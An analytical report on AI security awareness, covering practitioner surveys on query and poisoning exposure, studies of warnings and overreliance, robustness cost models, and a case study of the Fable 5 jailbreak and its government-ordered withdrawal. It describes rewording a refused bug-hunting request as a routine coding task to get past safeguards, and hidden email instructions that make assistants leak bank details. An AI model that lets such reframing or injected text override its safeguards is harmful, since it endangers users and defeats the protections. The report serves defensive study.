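| Queries | Papers on adversarial examples (11) | Papers on model stealing (40) | Practitioners' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None possible | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.6% |
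| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.5% |

The remaining 19.1 percent of practitioners didn't answer. Those who did mostly allowed either very few queries or any number, while most of the papers fell in between. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of researchers' efforts to reduce the number of queries, which many attacks have only partly achieved.

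The pattern was similar for poisoning. Of 16 papers in one review, 13 altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data and the other three altered more. In practice, 71.6 percent of participants said that outsiders had no access to their training data. But about one in six of these participants had taken more than half of their data from public sources such as the internet, where outsiders may have been able to alter it before the company collected it. Almost half of all participants took a model that someone else had trained and adapted it with their own data, so the model could already contain a backdoor when they received it.

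The academic attacks could still do harm. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries could work against 28.8 to 44.4 percent of the systems in their sample. The lower figure covers only systems that allowed at least 100 queries, and the higher one adds those that allowed fewer. Studying attackers with unrealistic powers is also useful, because a defence that stops them should stop weaker ones too. But an attack's success rate under those conditions does not measure how likely a real company is to suffer it.

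Most of the survey's participants were in Europe or North America. Each described a single project, and the researchers suggested picking "your favorite." Participants could report only the access they knew about, so the real exposure may have been greater. The researchers also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results are more representative of companies that build their own systems than of companies that rent a chatbot.

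### Did knowing about security make a difference?

Grosse and colleagues also found no evidence that people who knew more about AI security worked on less exposed systems.

The researchers measured knowledge by the number of years a person had worked in AI security, from none to more than ten. They compared this with features of the person's system, such as whether outsiders could see the training data or the model, how many queries outsiders could make, and how much data came from public sources. They did the same for other characteristics, including company size and experience with AI, making 56 comparisons in total. At the usual 5 percent threshold, that many comparisons would produce two or three false positives by chance. The researchers therefore divided 0.05 by 56 and accepted a result only if a relationship at least that strong would occur by chance less than 0.09 percent of the time.

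This precaution is sensible, but it makes small effects hard to find. With roughly 200 usable answers, a correlation would have to be about 0.23 to pass. The few that passed were between 0.23 and 0.34 in size, and they showed that people with more AI experience, and companies that were further along with AI, used less data from public sources. If security experience had an effect weaker than about 0.23, the survey would probably have missed it.

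There are other reasons why knowledge might matter without showing up in these figures. A public translation website, for example, has to accept text from strangers however much its engineers know about security. A knowledgeable engineer could watch for suspicious use, or advise hospitals not to rely on the translations without a human check, but the comparison covered only access, not defences of this kind. Companies with exposed products also have more reason to hire people with security experience. If those people then reduced the exposure somewhat, the two effects could cancel out in the figures. Finally, years of work are a rough measure of understanding, and the person who filled in the questionnaire may not have been the one who decided who could use the system.

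The result makes it unlikely that these practitioners' security experience strongly determined who could access their models. Grosse and colleagues suspect that business models and the type of application matter more, and conclude that regulation is needed to make AI systems more secure. Their suspicion is plausible, but the conclusion about regulation needs more evidence, since the survey didn't compare companies under different rules or measure whether less exposed systems suffered fewer attacks.

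### Has awareness risen since chatbots and agents spread?

The best recent figures on deployers come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The survey's fieldwork ran from August to December 2025. It found that 31 percent of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24 percent had security practices or processes to manage the risks of using it. About a third had no plans to introduce any, according to a summary by the law firm blog Alston Privacy.

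DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) polled 350 businesses by telephone in January and February 2024, all of which used AI or planned to. Of the 239 that already used it, 47 percent had no security practices specifically for AI, 13 percent were unsure, and the remaining 40 percent or so had some.

The surveys measured different groups, so the difference between 40 and 24 percent doesn't necessarily show a decline. The 40 percent is a share of businesses already using AI, while the 24 percent is a share of businesses either using or considering it, and those only considering it may not have needed any practices yet. The 2024 survey also concentrated on sectors where AI was common or an attack could do serious damage, and deliberately included many medium and large firms. DSIT warned that the survey's results weren't representative of British business. The 2025/2026 survey covered AI security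 for the first time, so it has no earlier figure of its own for comparison.

These percentages also don't measure knowledge directly. A rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot could count as a security practice, but it wouldn't protect a company whose email assistant follows instructions in a stranger's message. And a small firm with no AI-specific practices may still have good general ones. In the 2024 survey, 72 percent of businesses had a formal policy on cyber security risks.

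The 2024 interviewers, who had asked to speak to the person responsible for cyber security, also asked whether businesses expected AI companies to build particular security features into their models and systems. Thirty-nine percent said no and 33 percent were unsure, so little more than a quarter could have had a specific expectation. Most AI in these businesses came from outside suppliers, and a buyer who doesn't know what protection to expect can't easily tell whether a product lacks it. Among businesses without AI-specific practices, 14 percent said that they hadn't considered the matter or didn't know enough about it. The same share said that they didn't use AI for anything sensitive, which may have been a good reason not to have such practices.

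Recent academic work is too small or too indirect to fill the gap. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. But the study surveyed only 12 people, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Ten had worked with machine learning, which left only two to compare them with.

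*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (August 2026) is about staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. The researchers first asked what challenges the staff had met when using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They then presented five risks specific to these models, because security experts might not have them in mind. This order helps separate what people think of themselves from what they recognise when someone describes it. Three years after ChatGPT became popular, the researchers still didn't assume that security professionals would know these risks.

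These studies don't show how much awareness has risen, because none of the surveys asked comparable groups the same question before and after agents spread. More practitioners have probably heard of prompt injection than in 2023, given how much security researchers now write about it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* reports that even practitioners who know about the threats struggle to evaluate their own systems, and attributes this partly to how little universities teach about the subject.

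Agents also make older questions about access less useful. Grosse and colleagues asked whether a third party could query a model. A company whose assistant is open only to employees would truthfully have answered no. But if that assistant reads incoming email, anyone who knows an employee's address can put text in front of the model without logging in. Researchers who survey deployers in 2027 should ask them whether their AI reads anything written by strangers, and what it can then do without a person's approval.

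## Does knowing about weaknesses change how AI is used and deployed?

People who worry about low awareness assume that someone who doesn't know about an AI system's weakness will trust it too much and therefore set it up unsafely, which eventually causes harm. For example, a letting agent who has never heard of prompt injection might connect an AI assistant to the office inbox and let it send replies without approval. A stranger's email with hidden instructions could then make the assistant forward the tenants' bank details.

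Any step in this reasoning could be wrong. The agent might already distrust AI, or know about the risk and connect the assistant anyway because a rival agency answers emails within a minute. Perhaps nobody will ever send the malicious email. Even if ignorance is the cause, telling the agent about prompt injection may not change what they do.

### Do people who know less trust AI more?

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company, all of them would have aimed new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

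In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI. They then rated how much they would use a chatbot to write four assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Students with ten more correct answers gave ratings about half a point lower on average. In a survey of 401 online workers, those who scored lower on a similar test reported using AI tools more often. The pattern also appeared across 27 countries, although adjusting for differences in life expectancy, schooling and income weakened it by about 40 percent.

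In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more interested in using it, even though they thought it was less capable and feared its effects on humanity more. Misplaced trust therefore doesn't quite explain their interest. They were also more likely to find AI magical and feel awe at it, which Tully and colleagues think is the reason. The pattern reversed for tasks that people don't associate with human qualities such as humour or emotion, where people who knew more were keener to use AI.

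Careless answers may account for part of this. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and land near the middle of a usage scale, which is probably higher than most people's real usage. In the student study, 41.9 percent failed an attention check. The result held when the researchers excluded them, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

A bigger problem for the chain is that the tests measured general knowledge of AI, and a person can know what training data is without having heard of prompt injection. The studies also didn't teach participants anything, so they can't show whether learning about a weakness makes people more careful. They support the weaker claim that people who know less about AI tend to be keener on it. That keenness becomes dangerous when it leads to overreliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025)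 defines as relying on language models beyond what their capabilities warrant.

Companies have a commercial reason not to teach the public more about AI. Tully and colleagues suggest that businesses could gain by marketing AI as magical to people who know less about it. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) points out that such marketing may also lead customers to overestimate what AI can do.

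### Do organisations deploy AI without knowing the risks?

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64 percent of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37 percent a year earlier. That 64 percent includes 40 percent whose organisations review their tools periodically and 24 percent whose organisations assess them only once. A single assessment can quickly go out of date because the developer may update the model or an employee may connect it to another program.

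The respondents were probably more security-minded than most businesses. The British government's 2025/2026 survey found that only 24 percent of businesses using or considering AI had security practices for it. The Forum's question also doesn't measure the quality of the checks, which might range from hiring experts to attack a tool to reading the vendor's brochure.

Ignorance of the risk can't explain most of the missing checks. In the same survey, 87 percent of respondents thought the risk from AI vulnerabilities had grown during 2025, yet 36 percent had no process for assessing AI tools. Even if all of the 13 percent who didn't see a growing risk lacked a process, another 23 percent saw the risk growing and still had none. They may have known about the risk only in general terms. The World Economic Forum suggests another reason: the market's drive to adopt new AI features often outpaces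 security readiness.

Security professionals should know the risks better than most, and their use of AI is growing fast. WICPA's *Survey* (2026), an article from an American accountants' institute, reports that the share of IT and security professionals actively using AI in their cybersecurity strategy rose from 50 to 78 percent in a year. Over the same period, the share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects and responds to threats rose from 45 to 63 percent. Finding out about the shortcomings clearly didn't put most of them off, and they could be making a sensible choice, since a tool with serious shortcomings may still be better than no tool.

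Some evidence suggests that competition encourages companies to play down what they know. AI companies know that their chatbots make medical errors, but many have dropped the warnings that used to accompany medical answers (O'Donnell, *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*). Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, suggested that companies might be doing this to win trust as they compete for users. That is an outsider's guess, and the companies may also think their models have improved enough not to need the warnings.

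*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, gives a clearer example. It cites a US Federal Trade Commission case against Evolv, a company that marketed an AI scanner for detecting weapons. According to the review, the scanner failed to detect handguns, and Evolv removed negative findings from a report it had commissioned. Evolv settled the case in December 2024. If this summary is right, the company knew about the weakness and its customers didn't, so better-informed customers might have made a difference.

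Companies sometimes restrict their AI products after flaws are revealed. The South African news service Medical Brief reports that Google removed several AI-generated health summaries from its search results after investigations revealed inaccuracies. These were weaknesses only in the broad sense, since nobody had attacked the summaries. Google surely knew already that language models make mistakes, but now it knew that particular summaries were wrong, and so did the public. A reported jailbreak also led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but in that case a government intervened.

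### Is every weakness worth fixing?

Unsafe deployment leads to harm only if someone exploits the weakness. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argued that most companies shouldn't pay for robust models, which attackers can't easily fool. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing power as training a standard one, and it usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

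They set out the trade-off in a simple model. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles everything else. The calculation then needs four numbers:

- A is the accuracy of the ordinary model on ordinary inputs.
- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- z is the accuracy that the company loses by switching to the robust model.
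- r is the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake.

If an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm per input is (1 − p)(1 − A) + rp for the ordinary model and (1 − A + z)(1 − p + rp) for the robust model. The two are equal when z, the accuracy the robust model loses, is rpA / (1 − p + rp). The robust model is worth having only if z is smaller than that.

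When an attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake, the formula simplifies to z = pA. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that is 95 percent accurate and receives one attack in every 100 inputs. In that case, the company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05 percent accurate. The table applies the same formula to other cases and shows the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting, in percentage points.

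| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as a mistake | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |

Whether a robust model is worth using depends heavily on p, the share of inputs that are attacks, and r, the relative cost of each attack. If attacks are common and very costly, a robust model would be worth having even if it got only about half of its ordinary inputs right. If attacks are rare and cost little, almost any loss of accuracy is too much. Raff and colleagues use loans to illustrate how an ordinary error differs from an attack. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, or a court can make them, but a criminal may have moved the money abroad.

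Training costs make robustness harder to justify. Suppose training the robust model costs D more per input, and an attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. The robust model is then worth using only if each mistake costs more than D / (pA − z). In the 95 percent example, if the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, a mistake has to cost at least 222 times as much as the extra training per input.

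To do this calculation, a company needs to know that its model is vulnerable and have some idea of how often people attack it. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's answers to find a likely upper limit on p. For instance, if experts examine 300 random inputs and find no attacks, the company can be about 95 percent confident that attacks make up less than 1 percent of inputs. This works only if the experts can recognise attacks.

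Raff and colleagues mainly advise distinguishing robustness, a property of the model, from security, which also covers everything around it. The distinction was already in the 2023 paper, and the version published in 2025 applies it to eight documented cases. In one, criminals in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a tax office's facial recognition system and fraudulently obtained 77 million dollars. The researchers suggest that the office could have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys. Robust models seemed most useful where an earlier break-in had exposed the model's data, or where attackers could take the product apart on their own computers, as with antivirus software.

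Other researchers also look beyond the model. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that a certified defence doesn't yet make a system secure, and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more protection than they get. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) defines AI security to include protecting models from theft and containing AI agents that may be malicious.

Raff and colleagues make an exception for governments, banks and companies whose models many others build on, because attackers have more to gain from attacking them. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies block easier kinds of attack, so they advise every company to plan for robustness in the long run.

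Their case is strongest for the systems they mostly had in mind, such as image classifiers and fraud detectors. They chose the values for different kinds of attack by judgment rather than measurement, and rated data poisoning as unrealistic for the average company. The later work by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners suggests that this rating was too optimistic for models trained on text from the open internet. AI agents change the values too. Anyone can email the letting agent, so trying an attack takes almost no effort, and the bank details may be worth a lot. But their security advice still applies, because the letting agent can stop the assistant from sending anything without approval, however vulnerable the model is.

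### Do warnings help?

The most common warning is a line of text under the chat window. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three cases, students chose between two diagnoses and then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent of the time without it.

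The warning may have made little difference because the students already gave the advice only about half the weight usual in such experiments. The study was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis ran from less than half to more than two and a half times the odds without a warning. The researchers also designed every case to fit both diagnoses, so the experiment measured whether students followed advice, not whether they caught mistakes.

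Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured whether people could tell good advice from bad. They recruited 400 online workers in the US and asked each to answer two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimate the number of objects in two pictures. Participants answered alone first, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. The researchers made sure that bad advice was common. One group saw a reminder to verify the information, another saw the model's uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and a third got advice that supported an answer without stating it.

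The results for the logic questions, among people whose first answer differed from the advice, were as follows:

| Group | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

The reminder looks best because people who saw it followed less bad advice without following less good advice. The other two interventions mostly made people follow the model's advice less, whether it was right or wrong, which can leave them no better off. The groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they finally got right.

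The reminder's success may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues found that the ratio of following good advice to following bad advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the reminder. But they made 12 comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks, and only this one was significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.04). None of the interventions improved the ratio on the estimation task. Participants also answered only four questions, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears every time.

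Blanchard and colleagues' review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covered. In one study, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false information influenced them just as much. People can believe that AI makes mistakes without suspecting that they are looking at one. Similarly, in the experiment with secretly compromised AI agents, fewer than one in ten of those who had seen a general disclaimer noticed anything odd.

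Even training that goes well beyond a short warning may not fully protect people from AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions contained deliberate errors for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. Those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower. The course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained group.

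### Information about a particular answer

Warnings may work better when they apply to the specific answer the user is reading. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right.

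The wording of an AI's answer can strongly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave people trivia answers introduced by different phrases, and let them either rely on the model or look up the answer. Nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", but 52 percent did when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96 percent did when it began "I am certain it's". All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but the gaps are far too large to be chance.

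This helps only if the model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. Researchers measure this by taking random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer and checking how often the model was more confident in the correct one. A coin toss would score 50 percent and a perfect model 100. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), scores on realistic factual questions cluster between 70 and 85 percent. In one scenario, a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5 percent. Out of 100 questions, it would answer at most 37 correctly and about two incorrectly, and leave the rest unanswered.

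Users may also misjudge how confident a model is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, call the difference between a model's confidence and users' perception of it a calibration gap. They narrowed the gap by matching the wording of the model's explanations to its internal confidence.

Sources also help by making an answer easier to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which adding sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on correct ones. Adding explanations made them rely more on both. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing without giving the reader anything new to check it against.

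Blanchard and colleagues also describe a promising experiment, covering three kinds of task, in which telling people where a system tends to fail helped them detect errors. For example, a birdwatcher who knows that an app confuses young gulls can check those identifications and trust it on robins. Such descriptions are closer than general warnings to the knowledge that vulnerability researchers produce, because they link a weakness to a situation the user can recognise.

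But these experiments were about mistakes, and an attacker can work around the same signals. Hidden instructions in a document could tell a model to sound certain, and the user might check the answer against that same document. A model that has followed an attacker's instructions may also express no uncertainty. So expressed uncertainty and sources are useful against ordinary errors, but users shouldn't count on them to reveal an attack.

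### What phishing training achieved

Organisations have trained employees to spot phishing for years, so they have much better evidence on training than AI researchers do. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which UC San Diego Health sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. It randomly divided them into five groups of roughly 3,950. In four groups, employees who clicked the link in an email saw a training page. The pages differed in whether they were interactive and whether they discussed the email the employee had just fallen for. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page.

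On average across the ten emails, about 14 percent of the control group clicked. The rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups, so the training prevented roughly one click in eight. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but almost 31 percent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

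Employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had just taken it were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months earlier.

Part of the problem was that few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, typically about a tenth of recipients per email. More than half of visits ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed the training less than a quarter of the time. Those who completed interactive training were 19 percent less likely to click on later emails. But people who finish a training exercise may be more careful to begin with, so Ho and colleagues can't say whether the training caused the difference.

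The trial is evidence against the training organisations usually provide, and weaker evidence against good training. Ho and colleagues also cite a smaller trial in which training worked no better than emails warning of consequences for anyone who failed again, which suggests that employees benefited more from being reminded than from what they were taught. A reminder at the right moment might also help AI users, but its effect would wear off.

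Training employees to spot prompt injection is harder than training them to spot phishing. An employee who looks closely at a phishing email can often find something wrong with it, such as a strange address. Injected instructions may be invisible to the employee, for example if they are written in white text on a white background, and an AI assistant may act on them before anyone reads the message. A course could still teach people not to connect an assistant to their inbox.

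### Awareness or safer design?

Safer design has a clear advantage over training users because it doesn't depend on them paying attention. Suppose a company gives 1,000 employees an assistant that reads incoming email. Training has to work on every employee, including on busy days, whereas an administrator can block the assistant's access to payroll files once for everybody. Asking employees to approve each outgoing message is a weaker protection, because they may get used to clicking "yes". Blocking access and requiring approval both make the assistant less convenient, so the company has to know enough about the risks to decide that the protection is worth it.

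Even a warning may do more good when it is built into the system. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* describes a test in which researchers asked chatbots 300 medical questions, each containing an invented detail such as a non-existent disease. The chatbots often described the invented details as if they were real. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt greatly reduced these errors. The task was different from the medical students', so the results aren't directly comparable. An attacker might also get round such a warning, whereas a limit on the assistant's access would still apply.

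Knowledge therefore probably has the most effect on people who choose the tools and set their permissions. This fits Grosse and Ebert's finding that workplace rules, but not employees' own concern, predicted risky connections at work. The evidence for deployers is still indirect, since the experiments on warnings and training tested users. Grosse and colleagues' 2024 survey is also evidence against such an effect, since it found no clear link between practitioners' security experience and how exposed their systems were.

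Deployers need to know more than that AI has vulnerabilities. A letting agency, for example, needs to know who can put text where its AI assistant will read it, what the assistant can do in response, and roughly how much harm a successful attack would do. It can then decide to keep bank details where the assistant can't access them, or conclude that an assistant that only drafts property descriptions needs no special protection.

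Legal responsibility gives deployers a reason to act on the weaknesses they know about. In a 2024 case that Blanchard and colleagues describe, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the airline's website had the correct information elsewhere. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. If courts rule the same way in other cases, a company can't rely on a disclaimer to pass the risk to its customers.

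Users still benefit from knowing about weaknesses when they decide for themselves how to deploy AI, for instance when they connect an assistant to a personal inbox. Advice about that decision will probably help them more than a general warning that AI can fail. Policymakers matter most where companies already know the risk but would lose business by being more careful than their competitors. Telling those companies about the weakness again won't change much, but a rule that applies to all of them could.

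## What happened when a government acted on a reported weakness in Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable AI models, off the market because of a reported jailbreak. It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Officials had about a day to judge the jailbreak's severity and had no agreed way to measure it.

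Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding security bugs in important software before criminals do. Claude Fable 5 was for everybody and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It also warned at the launch that probably no model could ever resist every jailbreak.

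### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that other companies' models worried him too. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon.

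Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which also relies on unnamed sources, makes Amazon's approach sound more deliberate. In this version, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called between then and Friday morning. Amazon has declined to discuss the details.

The accounts of Friday 12 June differ more seriously. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic could also have chosen to fix the jailbreak. But 90 minutes would hardly have been enough to build and test a fix, so Anthropic could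 probably only withdraw the models or refuse.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. Under US export rules, sharing a controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

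### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon's report wasn't public, but Anthropic had privately shown it to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. She described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security, and wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

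The researchers had given Fable 5 and two other Claude models programs with known security bugs, along with new code containing bugs they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but did much of the same work when the researchers presented it as an ordinary programming task. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" in an interview with The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2026), because people who defend software make such requests every day.

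On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor bugs that were already known. On 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, it added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a bug. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns said such demonstrations were the main issue. These demonstrations may be the same thing as Moussouris's test scripts, since one way to check a fix is to see whether the exploit still works.

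"Working as intended" therefore seems a slightly too favorable description. Under the rules Anthropic published in July, developing exploits is a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block, and Anthropic itself called the finding a borderline case.

But a model can break its rules without giving attackers anything new. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same bugs. All eight other models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and preparing to go public, so it had an obvious interest in this result. Still, it named the models, so anyone with the report could repeat the test. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, also said the findings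 didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a bug before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for bugs to exploit. This is true of every capable coding model, so it is a reason to worry about them in general, as Jassy apparently did, but it doesn't explain why the government restricted only Anthropic's.

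### The administration's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

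The administration's better argument rests on Fable 5's connection to Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit security bugs better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same bugs hardly matters. A bypass discovered within three days might be the first sign that the safeguards as a whole were weak, and officials couldn't rule that out in an afternoon.

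Earlier test results may have added to the worry. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK AI Security Institute had taken hours to develop a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked on single exchanges, and days to extend it to longer agent tasks. Anthropic had reported this itself when it released the model, but maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

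Finding one narrow jailbreak isn't strong evidence that a universal one is close, because every well-studied model has narrow ones. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models. Press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite suggest that officials went further and insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. That same month, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so if the press accounts are right, officials were demanding something that a scientist in the same department had proved impossible.

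### Other possible motives

The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic had also damaged trust by adding about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved to use Mythos. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

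The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the controls without being the main reason for them. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, raised this suspicion in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. He accepted that some models might need export restrictions but wanted a transparent process based on risk, and he asked whether national security or "something else" had driven this decision.

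The public couldn't check the government's reasoning, because the government didn't publish it. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations the department had relied on, whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, and what it would take to lift the controls. A department with a written standard for jailbreaks could have answered most of these questions from its files.

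### How much weight the experts' objections deserve

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that it had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening. The total later reached nearly 150. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting bugs. They argued that taking such models away from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were improving quickly.

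The number of signatures is weaker evidence about the jailbreak than it seems, because the signatories hadn't read Amazon's report and had no independent knowledge of what Amazon had found. Moussouris herself said they hadn't read it, and took this as a sign of how strongly her colleagues felt. They could still judge from their own work how much defenders need these tools and how well rival models perform.

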